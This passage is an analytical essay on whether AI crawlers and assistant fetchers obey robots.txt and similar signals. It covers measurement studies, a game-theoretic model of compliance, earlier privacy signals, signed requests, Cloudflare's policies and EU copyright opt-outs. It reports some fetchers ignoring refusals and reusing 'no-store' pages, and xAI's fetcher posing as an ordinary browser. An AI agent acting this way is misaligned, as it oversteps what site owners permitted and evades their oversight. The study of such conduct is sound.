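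Compliance depends heavily on who runs the client. In one set of tests, most of the large companies' crawlers obeyed the file, while most of the fetchers that outside developers had connected to ChatGPT never checked it.

### Four files on one university website

Researchers at Duke University used their institution's logs to study 130 bots that gave a name, and many that didn't, across 36 websites over 40 days. They also ran an experiment on one busy site, serving four successively stricter versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. The stricter versions set a crawl delay (a wait between requests), then limited clients to one part of the site, and finally disallowed everything.

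The compliance rate is the share of requests that obey the rule in force. In simplified form, the three rates are:

```
crawl delay    =  requests made after a long enough wait / all requests
endpoint rule  =  requests for the permitted part / all requests
full disallow  =  requests for robots.txt / all requests
```

The last formula relies on robots.txt being the only thing a client may still fetch when the file disallows everything else. The average compliance rates were 0.618 for the crawl delay, 0.314 for the endpoint rule and 0.261 for the full disallow. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the main findings: scrapers comply less as the rules get stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely check the file at all.

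The exact rates are harder to interpret. Suppose the patient forum disallows everything, and its log shows these requests from one client:

```
09:00:00   /robots.txt
09:00:02   /threads/dizziness
09:00:05   /threads/insurers
09:00:09   /robots.txt
09:00:11   /threads/marriage
```

Two of the five requests are for robots.txt, so the client's compliance rate is 2/5, or 0.4, even though it read the refusal twice and ignored it both times. A client that doesn't read the file scores 0 whether it takes a single thread or all 40,000 posts. A crawler that reads the file and leaves scores 1. A crawler that read the file yesterday and stays away today makes no requests, so it has no score for today. An average of 0.261 therefore doesn't mean that 26% of the clients complied.

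The three averages are also hard to compare. A client that visits once an hour satisfies almost any crawl delay without reading it, but a client that fetches pages can't satisfy a full disallow by accident. Compliance could therefore look worse under the stricter file even if clients paid equal attention to every rule. Crawl delay also isn't part of RFC 9309, so a crawler can ignore it and still follow the standard.

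The standard also lets a crawler use a saved copy of robots.txt, normally for up to 24 hours. Each time the researchers changed the file, a compliant crawler could have kept using the old version for the first of the 14 days that the new one was up.

Anybody can label a request as coming from GPTBot, so a scraper that uses the name can lower GPTBot's score. The results for "AI Assistants" are also the same as those for ChatGPT-User alone, so a site owner can't learn much from them about assistants in general.

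These flaws affect the measured rates more than the finding that some crawlers rarely check robots.txt. A crawler that fetches pages for weeks without requesting the file is very unlikely to be following the file's current rules.

### Large companies' crawlers and small developers' fetchers

In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested whether crawlers fetch any pages from sites that disallow them. They built two small websites. One used the asterisk group to disallow every crawler, and the other disallowed AI crawlers by name. They linked to both from pages they controlled, including personal websites, and waited six months, from September 2024 to March 2025. They also checked the network addresses that requests came from, in case other software was using a crawler's name.

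Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven complied with the file: Amazonbot, Applebot, ClaudeBot, GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot, Meta-ExternalAgent and CCBot, which gathers pages for Common Crawl. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file and fetched pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once and didn't read the file. The researchers couldn't explain that visit, since ChatGPT-User is supposed to fetch pages only at a user's request and they hadn't made one.

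This is good evidence that the best-known training crawlers obeyed a plain refusal at the time. A dozen other crawlers on the researchers' list, including PerplexityBot, never visited, so the result doesn't cover them. The two sites were also new, with only a little text and a few images, so companies had little reason to break the rules. A crawler might behave differently on a large newspaper's site if its operator badly wants the archive.

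In November 2024, Liu and colleagues also tested assistants by asking them to fetch pages. The built-in assistants of ChatGPT and Meta requested robots.txt first and did not fetch pages it disallowed. ChatGPT also had a store of apps by outside developers, some of which fetched web pages with their own software. Liu and colleagues asked each of the 5,000 most popular apps to open a page on a site the researchers controlled. They then grouped apps that shared a network address or a domain, which left 23 distinct crawlers.

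| What the third-party crawler did | Number |
|---|---|
| Never fetched robots.txt | 20 |
| Usually didn't fetch it | 1 |
| Fetched it incorrectly because of a bug | 1 |
| Fetched and obeyed it | 1 |

Someone using one of these apps would probably think ChatGPT was reading the page. The forum could disallow ChatGPT-User, and OpenAI could respect that, but an app's developer would still fetch the thread under another name. Many of these developers probably never thought about robots.txt, since common tools for fetching web pages don't check it unless programmed to. The result is the same for the forum, but neglect is easier to correct than deliberate evasion. A company that runs an app store could require its developers to check the file.

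Some disobedience may also come from misreading, because of errors in the file or in the software that parses it. About 1% of the popular sites the researchers studied had mistakes in robots.txt, such as a path without its opening slash. The researchers also estimated that a parser from an earlier study misread about 10% of files until its authors corrected it.

### ChatGPT-User from 2024 to 2026

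Researchers have tested ChatGPT-User repeatedly, with differing results. In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues picked five websites that publish unique, constantly changing information and refuse AI bots. They found clear instances of ChatGPT-User and PerplexityBot accessing that information. An assistant might have found the same facts in a search index or on another site, so the researchers also set up their own server. They logged ChatGPT-User fetching addresses that robots.txt disallowed, at a time when OpenAI promised in its documentation that the bot would obey the file.

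| When | Who tested | What ChatGPT-User did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Liu and colleagues | read the file and stayed away |
| Between September 2024 and March 2025 | Liu and colleagues | came once, unasked, and didn't read the file |
| Published in 2025 | Cui and colleagues | fetched disallowed pages |
| August 2025 (published) | Corral and colleagues | stopped when disallowed |
| September to November 2026 | Chen and colleagues | didn't request the file |

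Corral and colleagues work for Cloudflare, which sells tools for blocking AI crawlers and so benefits when site owners distrust robots.txt. That is a reason to read its accusation against Perplexity with some care. Its finding that ChatGPT-User obeyed robots.txt is easier to trust, because Cloudflare has little to gain from reporting it.

The mixed results in 2024 and 2025 may reflect different versions of ChatGPT, or different ways it reached a page. OpenAI dropped its promise for ChatGPT-User in December 2025, and the newest test as of late 2026 found no sign of the client checking the file. A site owner who added a rule for ChatGPT-User in 2024 may still be relying on it.

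### Three companies' fetchers in late 2026

The newest test covered the fetchers of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Chen and colleagues put pages on two websites of their own and asked each company's model questions about those pages through its developer interface. They gave each company an address with a different tag, so they could recognize its requests even if its fetcher used a false name.

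In 99.9% of cases, Claude-User had requested robots.txt within the hour before it requested a page. The researchers saw no requests for the file from ChatGPT-User, and none that they could link to xAI. They conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honor robots.txt.

That conclusion goes a little beyond the experiment. Both websites allowed every crawler to fetch everything, so the experiment couldn't test whether a fetcher would ignore a refusal. It shows that Claude-User reads robots.txt, but not whether it obeys the file. The evidence about xAI is even weaker. Its fetcher identifies itself as an ordinary Mac browser, and the researchers couldn't put their tag on the address of robots.txt, so they wouldn't have recognized a request for the file from xAI.

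Still, a fetcher can't act on a refusal without the file's contents. OpenAI could use a copy that another of its crawlers had collected, but its documentation gives no reason to expect that.

The share of requests that go to robots.txt is a poor measure of disobedience. Suppose a crawler reads the forum's file once, keeps a copy for the day and fetches 665 pages that the file allows. It has obeyed every rule, but only 0.15% of its requests are for robots.txt. The share was 40% for the client in the short log above, which obeyed none of the rules. A low share can mean that clients ignore the file, remember it or fetch many pages from each site. To tell these apart, a researcher has to compare each page request with the rules that applied to it.

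xAI's fetcher would be hard to refuse even if it read the file. It sent a median of six requests for each question, and its requests came from more than a thousand networks. In a random sample of 100 requests, only 38 came from hosting companies, where one would expect to find a company's fetcher. xAI's documentation doesn't give its fetcher a name, so the forum's operator has nothing to write after "User-agent".

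The researchers also tested the Retry-After header, which an overloaded server can send with an error to specify how many seconds the client should wait before trying again. They set it to ten seconds, and no fetcher waited that long and then retried. OpenAI's retried too early after one type of error and did not retry after another. Anthropic's did not retry after either, which at least spared the server more requests. xAI's sent its usual burst of overlapping requests. A small forum that wants to limit the load from agents therefore has to enforce a limit itself, because asking them to slow down may not work.

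### Refusing after a company has a copy

Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, used invented details to test whether a new refusal takes effect within a few days, as a site owner might expect. Their server gave every visitor a slightly different version of each page. For example, it might send Brave's crawler a page on which an invented potter lives in Leeds, and Google's crawler one on which she lives in Cork. If a chatbot later answers "Leeds", its information probably came from Brave's copy.

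One match could be a coincidence, so the researchers ignored any link between a chatbot and a crawler based on a single detail. They ran 20 such websites for two months with no robots.txt, then questioned 22 chatbots about them in March and April 2026. Eighteen chatbots returned details the researchers could trace. The researchers then took ten sites offline, disallowed all crawlers on the other ten, and repeated the questions one and two weeks later.

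Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept returning content from both groups of sites. ChatGPT still gave details that only OAI-SearchBot had received, and Claude gave details that only Brave's crawler had received. Duck.ai, the chatbot of the search engine DuckDuckGo, was the only one that stopped in both cases.

This isn't evidence of disobedience, because the companies had collected the pages while nothing forbade it, and robots.txt governs what a crawler may fetch, not what must be deleted. (Some crawler names appeared only in answers about the ten disallowed sites, so a few might have fetched pages after the refusal, but the researchers caution that this doesn't establish it.) Search indexes may also take longer than two weeks to update. But if the forum's operator adds a refusal after a member complains, her posts may keep appearing in answers for at least a couple of weeks.

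Ten of the 18 chatbots in the experiment returned content collected by a search engine's crawler, and in many cases the search engine belonged to another company. Anthropic's use of Brave is public knowledge, but Perplexity and Alibaba's chatbot Qwen returned details that only Google's crawler had received, and neither arrangement was publicly documented.

Disallowing PerplexityBot therefore may not keep the forum's threads out of Perplexity's answers as long as Google is allowed to index them. The operator gave one company permission to include the forum in a search engine, and another company used the result to write answers. In Nissenbaum's terms, the recipient has changed, and nobody has asked the operator whether the original permission still applies. The operator could stop this by leaving Google's index, but then new patients would have trouble finding the forum.

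Companies also keep and share what their own fetchers collect. Chen and colleagues used one account to ask about a page, then used another account to ask a different question about it. In every completed trial, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered the second question from the stored page, without a new request to the server. OpenAI used its copy for about half an hour. Anthropic and xAI could keep giving outdated answers for a day or more after a page changed.

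This weakens the comparison between a fetcher and a browser. When a woman opens a thread in Chrome, her computer may store a copy, but Chrome doesn't show that copy to anyone else. If her assistant fetches the thread, the company may reuse its copy to answer other people's questions about the drug. This reduces the load on the forum, but "a user asked for this page" accurately describes only the first answer.

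### Artists who never get to refuse

All of these tests concern websites whose owners know how to edit robots.txt, but many people who object to AI training don't know how. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share their work online, 87% of whom earn money from it. More than 97% wanted some way to keep AI crawlers off their sites, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt.

After the researchers explained robots.txt to the artists who were new to it, 75% of them thought they would probably use it, but 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it. One wondered why companies would obey "a polite notice on a website" when copyright doesn't stop them. The crawler tests suggest this artist was roughly right about small developers' fetchers but too pessimistic about large companies' training crawlers.

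Of the 38 artists who knew about the file and had a personal website, 27 had never used it on their site, most often because they didn't know how. Nine had no control over its contents.

The researchers then looked at 1,182 artists' websites and found that more than three quarters used one of eight hosting services. Only the paid version of Wix let customers edit robots.txt directly, and none of the artists on that plan had done so. Squarespace offered a switch that disallows ten AI crawlers, and 49 of its 293 artists had turned it on. Beside the switch, Squarespace promises that the site "won't be scanned to train AI models", but the switch only changes robots.txt and can't block crawlers.

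Carbonmade, a portfolio service, disallowed GPTBot and CCBot for all of its customers by default. Every Carbonmade artist in the sample therefore had a refusal in place, whether or not they had ever thought about AI. None of the sampled artists on ArtStation, a far more popular service, had one.

So an artist's robots.txt mostly shows which company hosts the site. An agent guessing the artist's wishes would do better to use the survey, in which nearly all respondents wanted to keep AI crawlers out. The survey probably overstates opposition among artists as a whole, because the researchers recruited through artists' own networks, where people worried about AI may be more likely to respond. But even if a much smaller majority objected, the lack of a refusal would be poor grounds for assuming consent.

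### What happens after the fetch

Server logs record only who fetched a page and when, so studies that rely on them can't show how the page was used. If OpenAI trained a model on a forum thread that OAI-SearchBot had fetched for search, the forum's log would look the same as if OpenAI had used the thread only for search.

A crawler's name often doesn't identify its purpose, even when it fetches a page. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a new file where sites would set terms for AI agents, reports that more than a third of classifiable crawler requests came from bots with mixed uses. Liu and colleagues found that Meta used the same two names for fetching pages at a user's request and for gathering training data, although its documentation listed a separate name for user-requested fetches.

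Server logs aren't a reliable count of uses, because a stored copy can serve many answers without another request. An assistant can also fetch a page without its later answers reflecting it. In tests by Chen and colleagues, about 60% of OpenAI's later answers still gave the old version of a page after OpenAI had fetched the updated one.

The same researchers did test one instruction about what a company does with a page after fetching it. A site can mark a page "no-store" to ask recipients not to keep a copy. OpenAI and xAI reused such pages anyway. Anthropic did too until mid-October 2026, when it began to fetch the researchers' marked pages again for every question. On public websites, however, only 42% of its answers about marked pages respected the instruction. No-store is about storage, not purpose, but these results give little reason to assume that companies follow a site's instructions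 once they have the page.

Two of the studies looked at what models produce instead of what crawlers request. The test with invented details shows that a particular crawler's copy ended up in a chatbot's answer, but not whether anyone used the copy for training, because the chatbots were searching the web when they answered.

Cui and colleagues looked for more direct evidence of training by checking whether models had memorized sentences from websites. They judged that closed models had memorized 382 of 2,622 sentences and open models 93. The models produced sentences nearly identical to those in articles from some news sites that disallow AI bots. Those publishers would understandably take this as proof that somebody ignored their refusal.

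But a memorized sentence shows only that the text reached the model, not how it got there or what the site's file contained at the time. A company may have innocently collected the article before the publisher refused, or got it from another website that had republished it, as Fan and colleagues found with *New York Times* articles. It may also have got the text from Common Crawl. Cui and colleagues found 5,880 cases in which a site's rules for an AI company's own bot conflicted with its rules for Common Crawl's bot.

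A better test would combine the two methods. The forum could allow OAI-SearchBot, disallow GPTBot, and give the search crawler a page with invented details that appear nowhere else. Researchers would wait for OpenAI to release a model trained after the crawl, then question it about the page with web search turned off. If its answers included the details, OpenAI had probably trained on a page it was allowed to use only for search. Seiden and colleagues suggest extending their method to training over longer periods.

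Even then, the test would be informative only if the model knew the details. If it didn't, the forum still couldn't tell whether OpenAI had kept to the permitted purpose, because models can't repeat most of what they have trained on, and a company may discard an obscure page before training for reasons unrelated to the site's wishes. None of these studies included such a test. They show fairly well which crawlers stayed away when a site told them to, but not whether a company allowed to take a page for search used it only for search.

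## Whether voluntary compliance can last

Suppose the patient forum's robots.txt disallows both Claude-User and ChatGPT-User. A member who asks Claude to summarize a thread has to open the thread herself, while a member who asks ChatGPT, whose fetcher apparently doesn't check the file, may get the summary. Some of Claude's users will notice the difference. A company that honors signals can lose customers or data, and it may stop honoring them if its rivals don't.

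### A game between two companies

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each get 10 units of value a year from pages on the open web. A company that ignores signals gets 3 more from pages whose owners refused permission. But some owners notice and close their sites to every AI company, because they can't tell which one took the pages. For each company that ignores signals, A and B each lose 2 units. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

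| | B honors signals | B ignores signals |
|---|---|---|
| A honors signals | 10, 10 | 8, 11 |
| A ignores signals | 11, 8 | 9, 9 |

A and B each get one unit more by ignoring signals, whatever the other does. But if both ignore them, they get 9 each instead of the 10 they would get if both honored them. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It arises whenever the gain from ignoring signals is larger than the loss an offender causes itself (here 2) but smaller than the loss it causes all the companies together (here 4). The table leaves out the websites, which lose whenever a company ignores their signals.

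These numbers are invented, and the real gain probably varies a lot between uses. Fan and colleagues found that a small model trained without refused pages did about as well on tests of general knowledge as one trained with them. A company that trains chatbots may therefore gain less from the refused pages than it loses when sites close. If so, it should honor refusals whatever its rivals do. Honoring refusals is harder for an assistant, because its user has asked about a particular page and another page may not be a good substitute. This suggests that training crawlers will obey more reliably than fetchers, which is roughly what researchers have measured.

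Lee and Becker (2026), in *Your site, your rules*, argue that a search company has an unfair advantage if it uses one crawler for both search and training, because a small site can't refuse the training without risking its place in search results. A new company has no search traffic to offer, so sites lose little by refusing its crawler. Lee and Becker, who work at Cloudflare, think this disadvantage tempts new companies to be evasive in order to catch up.

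### Repeated dealing and identification

Companies meet this choice every year, and that can change the result. Suppose each company honors signals until the other ignores them, and then ignores them forever. A company that breaks the truce gets 11 instead of 10 in the first year and 9 instead of 10 in every later year. If it values each year's result at δ times the previous year's, it compares a gain of 1 now with these later losses:

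```
δ + δ² + δ³ + …  =  δ / (1 − δ)
```

The losses are at least as large as the gain if δ is 1/2 or more, so a moderately patient company would keep honoring signals. But this assumes that its rival would discover a violation within a year. If discovery takes k years, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/2, so a five-year delay requires a δ of at least 0.87. Outsiders may never discover that a company trained on a page it fetched for search, so voluntary compliance is weakest for promises about purpose.

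The threat is also odd because A would punish B by taking pages from websites that had done nothing wrong. A company that honors refusals out of respect for the people who made them could hardly do that. It makes more sense for websites to punish the offender, but they have to know who it is.

Suppose site owners close their sites only to the company that ignored their permissions. That company then bears the whole loss of 4, and its rival loses nothing.

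| | B honors signals | B ignores signals |
|---|---|---|
| A honors signals | 10, 10 | 10, 9 |
| A ignores signals | 9, 10 | 9, 9 |

Each offense still does the same total damage, but each company now does better by honoring signals, even if its rival doesn't. Websites don't need to catch every offense. If they catch an offender with probability q, ignoring signals is worth 13 − 4q on average, which is less than 10 when q is above 3/4.

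Search engines once had an even simpler reason to comply. As Cloudflare explained in 2025, their crawlers brought visitors to websites, so both sides gained. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) cites Cloudflare figures that show how this exchange has weakened. In mid-2025, Google's crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent to a site, while the figure was 1,700 for OpenAI and 73,000 for Anthropic. Yet Anthropic's crawler had obeyed robots.txt in the tests by Liu and colleagues months earlier. A website that gets nothing in return may well refuse even an obedient crawler, so compliance alone won't keep sites open.

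### P3P, Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Websites have used voluntary signals about data before. In 2002, W3C finished the Platform for Privacy Preferences, or P3P, which let a website describe in a machine-readable format what data it collected and for what purposes. A browser could compare this description with its user's preferences. Internet Explorer, then the dominant browser, used a short version of the description to decide whether to accept some cookies.

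Websites therefore had a reason to publish a description the browser would accept, but little reason to make it accurate. *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) found errors in about a third of the short descriptions on 33,139 websites. Thousands of sites had the same invalid description. Other browsers did little with P3P, and the W3C eventually declared it obsolete.

In P3P, the party that wanted the data described its own purposes. An AI agent does the same when it declares its purpose to a website to gain access, so P3P is a much better guide to that case than to whether AI companies will obey a refusal that a website writes.

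Do Not Track let users ask websites not to track them, through a header, `DNT: 1`, that the browser sent with each page request. Firefox, Internet Explorer and Safari all offered the setting in 2011. It cost browser makers almost nothing and appealed to their users, but websites that obeyed it gave up income from targeted advertising. Most websites ignored it. Visitors couldn't see what happened to their data, and the advertising industry and privacy advocates never agreed on what counted as tracking.

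Microsoft then turned on Do Not Track by default in Internet Explorer 10. Advertisers objected that the default was Microsoft's choice and not the user's, and Yahoo announced that it would ignore the Do Not Track header from that browser. W3C closed its working group in January 2019, citing a lack of adoption, and Firefox removed the setting in 2025.

AI signals have better prospects than Do Not Track in one respect, because a newspaper can block a crawler whose operator needs tomorrow's news, while people who sent Do Not Track could seldom do without the websites that ignored it. The argument about defaults is more worrying, because hosting companies and Cloudflare now write many robots.txt files for their customers. An AI company looking for an excuse could dismiss those files, as Yahoo dismissed Do Not Track signals that Microsoft had turned on by default.

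Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, is technically almost the same as Do Not Track, with the browser sending the header `Sec-GPC: 1`. But its designers tied it to Californians' existing right to stop businesses from selling their personal information, and California's rules require businesses to treat the header as a valid use of that right. In August 2022, the cosmetics chain Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle state claims that included ignoring the signal. Another California law requires browsers to offer a setting that sends this kind of signal from January 2027.

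Because the two headers are so similar, the comparison is good evidence that a legal duty can make businesses obey a signal they would otherwise ignore, though the newer signal's narrower and clearer meaning must also have helped. Investigators can check for violations from outside by loading a page with the signal on and watching whether it still sends data to advertisers. They can't watch an AI company choose its training data, so a law requiring companies to obey `train-ai=n` would also need some way to inspect their records.

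### Signed requests

Websites can punish only the companies they can identify, and any scraper can write "GPTBot" in its requests. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, replaces the written name with a cryptographic signature. A bot's operator keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key in an online directory. The bot signs every request with the private key and includes the directory's address. The website, or a company that filters traffic for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature. An impostor without the private key can't produce a valid signature. Cloudflare began accepting these signatures in July 2025.

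The forum could tell from a valid signature that OpenAI sent the request, but not whether OpenAI wants the thread for search, for training or to answer one user's question, unless OpenAI uses a different key or name for each purpose.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a more detailed credential, which a website could use to check that a visitor is an AI agent, that a particular person sent it, and that this person authorized what it is trying to do. The forum might then let a member's agent post, with a label, in a discussion otherwise for people only. But the member would have to link the agent to her identity, and people on a forum about a chronic illness often use nicknames for good reason. Lee and Becker acknowledge a similar problem with their own proposals, which may not work for people who can't risk being identifiable.

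Many agents also run on platforms that other companies own. Lee and Becker suggest that each request carry a header naming its operator and intended use, such as `Forwarded: for="openai";use="reference"`. This could help a site recognize small developers' fetchers in ChatGPT's app store, but it wouldn't guarantee that they use the content only as stated.

### Payment for pages and for answers

Pay per crawl, which Cloudflare opened as a private test in July 2025, lets a website charge crawlers instead of refusing them. If a crawler requests a page without having agreed to pay, the server can answer with code 402, "Payment Required", and the operator can then pay or go without. In the game, a company could then get its 3 extra units of value honestly, and it would do better to pay any price below 3 than to go without. The website would earn something too.

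A year later Cloudflare changed its charging scheme so that publishers earn money when their content shapes an AI answer, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*. Suppose an assistant fetches one thread from the forum and uses the stored copy in 200 answers. A charge per crawl earns the forum one payment, which it can check against its own log. A charge per answer could earn it 200 payments. This is fairer in principle but much harder for the forum to check, because only the AI company knows how many answers drew on the thread.

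Either way the money goes to the forum's operator, and the members who wrote about their side effects get none of it.

### Cloudflare's default settings

A single small forum can't pressure OpenAI by blocking it. Cloudflare might be able to, because more than 20% of web domains use its network and many of their owners keep the default settings.

In July 2026, Lee and Becker announced a plan to block both agents and training crawlers from pages with advertising on newly joined websites, starting September 15. Search crawlers would still get through, but crawlers that combine search with training, including Googlebot, would count as training crawlers. A site that blocked training would therefore have blocked Googlebot too.

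Cloudflare retreated from its July plan before it was due to take effect. Lee's *Say it once* announced in August that new customers who earn money from advertising would disallow training in robots.txt by default, and that other new customers would start with no restrictions. The default for agents on pages with advertising is less clear, because Lee gave no new one and PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026) treated the July plan as still in force.

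Lee also set four conditions for combined crawlers that want to keep visiting sites that refuse training. The crawler must respect a no-training preference in robots.txt. Its operator must let sites opt out of AI summaries, report which individual pages it made available for training, and show publicly that refusing training doesn't hurt a site's search results. The reporting condition is the most useful to the forum because it covers what happens after the crawler fetches a page. According to PPC Land, no major operator offered such reports in August.

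The Disallow AI Training setting, which arrived on September 15, blocks the training-only crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI at Cloudflare's network (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*). It lets in the combined crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft, which Cloudflare has labeled "Accountable", and Cloudflare relies on those companies not to train on what they fetch.

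The strongest enforcement therefore applies to crawlers with one declared purpose, several of which already obeyed robots.txt and would have stayed away anyway. For crawlers that combine purposes, the forum must again trust the operator's promise. Southern (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that Google and Apple honored training refusals at the time, but Bing's support for the robots.txt rule was still pending. Cloudflare had therefore given Microsoft's crawler the label before the crawler met the first of Lee's conditions.

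Cloudflare can penalize misbehaving bots by removing their "Verified" status, which Lee and Becker call "a deterrent with teeth". In October, Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) introduced continuing checks on whether these bots obey robots.txt and slow down when a server says they have sent too many requests. These checks raise q, the chance of catching an offender, but only for fetches that a site has refused outright. Neither Cloudflare nor the forum can see into a training run.

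Perplexity's case suggests the penalty has limits. Cloudflare removed Perplexity's Verified status in 2025, but Perplexity still says its user-triggered fetcher generally ignores robots.txt. It is also questionable for one private company to judge who deserves access to a fifth of the web, particularly when it sells blocking tools and collects payments from crawlers.

### Allowlists and agents.txt

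Some publishers, including Reuters and Time, now block AI bots by default and admit only those they have approved (Southern, 2026, *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*). Such an allowlist could reward honest operators, because a publisher can approve only companies with a good record. Combined with signed requests, it gives operators a reason to comply even when their rivals don't. But it favors companies big enough for publishers to have heard of, and is unlikely to include a graduate student's crawler or an agent running on a patient's laptop.

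Bandara and colleagues want websites to slow agents down instead of blocking them. They propose a file called agents.txt, with a section for each type of visitor. The forum's might contain:

```
[personal-agent]
allow: true
rate-limit: 100000 tokens/day

[training-crawler]
allow: false
```

A token is a piece of text about the length of a short word. If an average post has 100 tokens, a personal agent could read 1,000 posts a day, far more than the woman with the new prescription needs for a summary. The agent would need 40 days to copy all 40,000 posts for her own model. The limit roughly restores the effort that used to protect the forum, and nobody has to judge her reasons.

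The agent would state its purpose in headers sent with each request:

```
Agent-Identity: example-assistant/2
Agent-Represents: user/anonymous
Agent-Intent: personal-use
```

Other possible intents are search, training, commercial and research. The server reads the intent and applies the matching section of the file. Bandara and colleagues argue that this makes agents.txt "not an honor system", unlike robots.txt.

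The server can enforce the limits itself, but not the stated intent. A signature can prove that a known company sent the words "personal-use", but not that the company will discard the page after answering one question. As with P3P, a visitor has a reason to choose whichever description gets it access. The proposal's example file includes a section that refuses malicious bots, but those bots won't identify themselves as malicious.

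A declared intent could still be useful. A company that signs "personal-use" and then trains on the page has made a specific, recorded false statement to the website. It can't say afterwards that the file was ambiguous or that it never saw it. This matters most for large companies with reputations to lose, which also train the most widely used models.

### Whether an unblocked site has consented

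Lee writes that when a site disallows a crawler in robots.txt but doesn't block it, some operators already use the mismatch as a reason to disregard the file. Cloudflare offers blocking even on its free plan, so there is a respectable argument that an owner who only posts a file can't mind crawlers very much.

Many owners can't turn anything on, though. Some of the artists surveyed by Liu and colleagues couldn't edit robots.txt, let alone control the server. Other owners may not know that a crawler can ignore the file.

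The argument fails more completely for purpose-limited permissions. A server can send a page or withhold it, but it can't send the page for search only. If the forum wants new patients to find it through Google, it has to let Googlebot in, and then it can refuse training only by stating the refusal. If an operator treats access as consent to everything, a site owner has no way to allow search but refuse training. Many site owners want to do this. Rijo reports that 17% of Cloudflare's sites refuse AI training, while under 1% refuse search.

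Blocking also keeps out agents that a site would welcome. Bandara and colleagues complain that a blanket block treats a paying subscriber's assistant like a mass scraper. On the forum, such a block would shut out a tired patient's reading aid. Lee notes that a furniture store may want AI companies to crawl and even train on all its pages, so that its sofas come up when a shopper asks a chatbot for advice. Owners like these leave their servers open for particular visitors, and it would be strange to treat that as permission for everyone else.

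The argument is stronger when a site has neither blocked anyone nor posted a preference. An agent then has no refusal to honor, although it still can't assume the owner has agreed to training.

Operators would hurt their own interests by treating every unblocked page as open to their agents. Site owners would learn that stating a refusal doesn't work and would block every AI client they don't recognize, including those from companies that had honored the refusals.

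## What legal force the signals have

A signal has legal force only where some other law provides it. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on the patient forum's threads although the forum's file refuses AI training. In the European Union, the refusal can turn otherwise lawful copying into copyright infringement. In the United States, a federal judge has compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. The laws that can give a signal force mostly bind the companies that run crawlers and models, and apply much less to an agent that reads a page for one person.

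### The EU's exception for text and data mining

Training a model on a copyrighted text involves copying it, which normally requires permission. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining of material the miner can lawfully access. For content on the public web, rights holders can opt out of this exception by expressly reserving the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" (quoted in W3C, 2025).

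EU law therefore lets companies mine any thread they can lawfully open if the forum posts no reservation, a case classed as "unknown" in the IETF's vocabulary. If the forum posts a valid reservation, companies need a license or a different exception.

The reservation has to come from the rights holder, though, and the forum's operator wrote almost none of the posts. Each member normally owns the copyright in her own posts, and the operator has only the rights in them that its terms of use give it. The exception also applies to a separate EU right for people who invest in building databases, so the operator may have a right of its own to reserve. Some posts may have no copyright protection. "Same here, wore off after a week" is probably too short to be an original work, and copyright doesn't protect the fact that a drug made somebody dizzy.

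Article 3 of the directive gives research organizations a separate exception. Rights holders can't opt out of it, as heise's *AI Training* explains in its account of the German version. A university could probably train the drug-safety agency's classifier on the threads, whatever the forum's file contained. The agency itself might not count as a research organization, and a company building a commercial chatbot wouldn't.

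### When a reservation is machine-readable

The most detailed rulings on the form of a reservation come from Hamburg. In 2021, LAION, a German nonprofit that compiles datasets for AI research, downloaded a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a stock photo agency's website. Kneschke sued LAION. The agency had reserved its rights in its terms of use, which were written in ordinary prose.

Kneschke lost in two courts, but the courts disagreed about the reservation. In 2024, the Regional Court indicated that prose could be machine-readable, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION*. The court also required a reservation to be explicit and to identify clearly the content and use it covers, though it need not include the words "text and data mining". Technology's Legal Edge's *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (2025) reports that on December 10, 2025, the Higher Regional Court found that the agency's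 prose did not have the required form. That court also held that LAION could rely on the research exception, so Kneschke would have lost even if the reservation had been in a valid machine-readable file.

The appeal ruling is not final. *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, a summary of the case, lists it as pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

If the appeal court is right, the structured formats are much safer for the forum than a paragraph in its terms of use. But they may reserve less than the operator expects. The IETF's `train-ai=n` concerns only generative models, so a company could argue that the forum has left every other kind of mining open. TDMRep's value of 1 reserves all mining. If an operator mistakenly types `train-ai=no`, software may find no preference there, and a court that insists on machine-readable form might well accept that reading.

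The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on these questions. The closest thing to a ruling is Advocate General Maciej Szpunar's opinion of November 3, 2026, in *Like Company v Google*, the first generative AI case to reach the Court. An advocate general advises the judges, who have begun deliberating and may decide differently.

The case concerns a Hungarian publisher that accuses Google of training Gemini on its articles and reusing them in Gemini's answers. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, considers the training questions hypothetical because nothing shows that Google trained on the articles. He discusses them anyway but warns that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional. He thinks the mining exception generally covers training language models unless the rights holder has opted out.

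Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a way to opt out and specifically mentions Google-Extended. He would even accept a reservation in a site's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. A reservation that was too obscure for crawlers in 2021 could therefore meet that test in 2026, because language models now read terms of use without much trouble. AI companies could then no longer assume that checking robots.txt would find every refusal.

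### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

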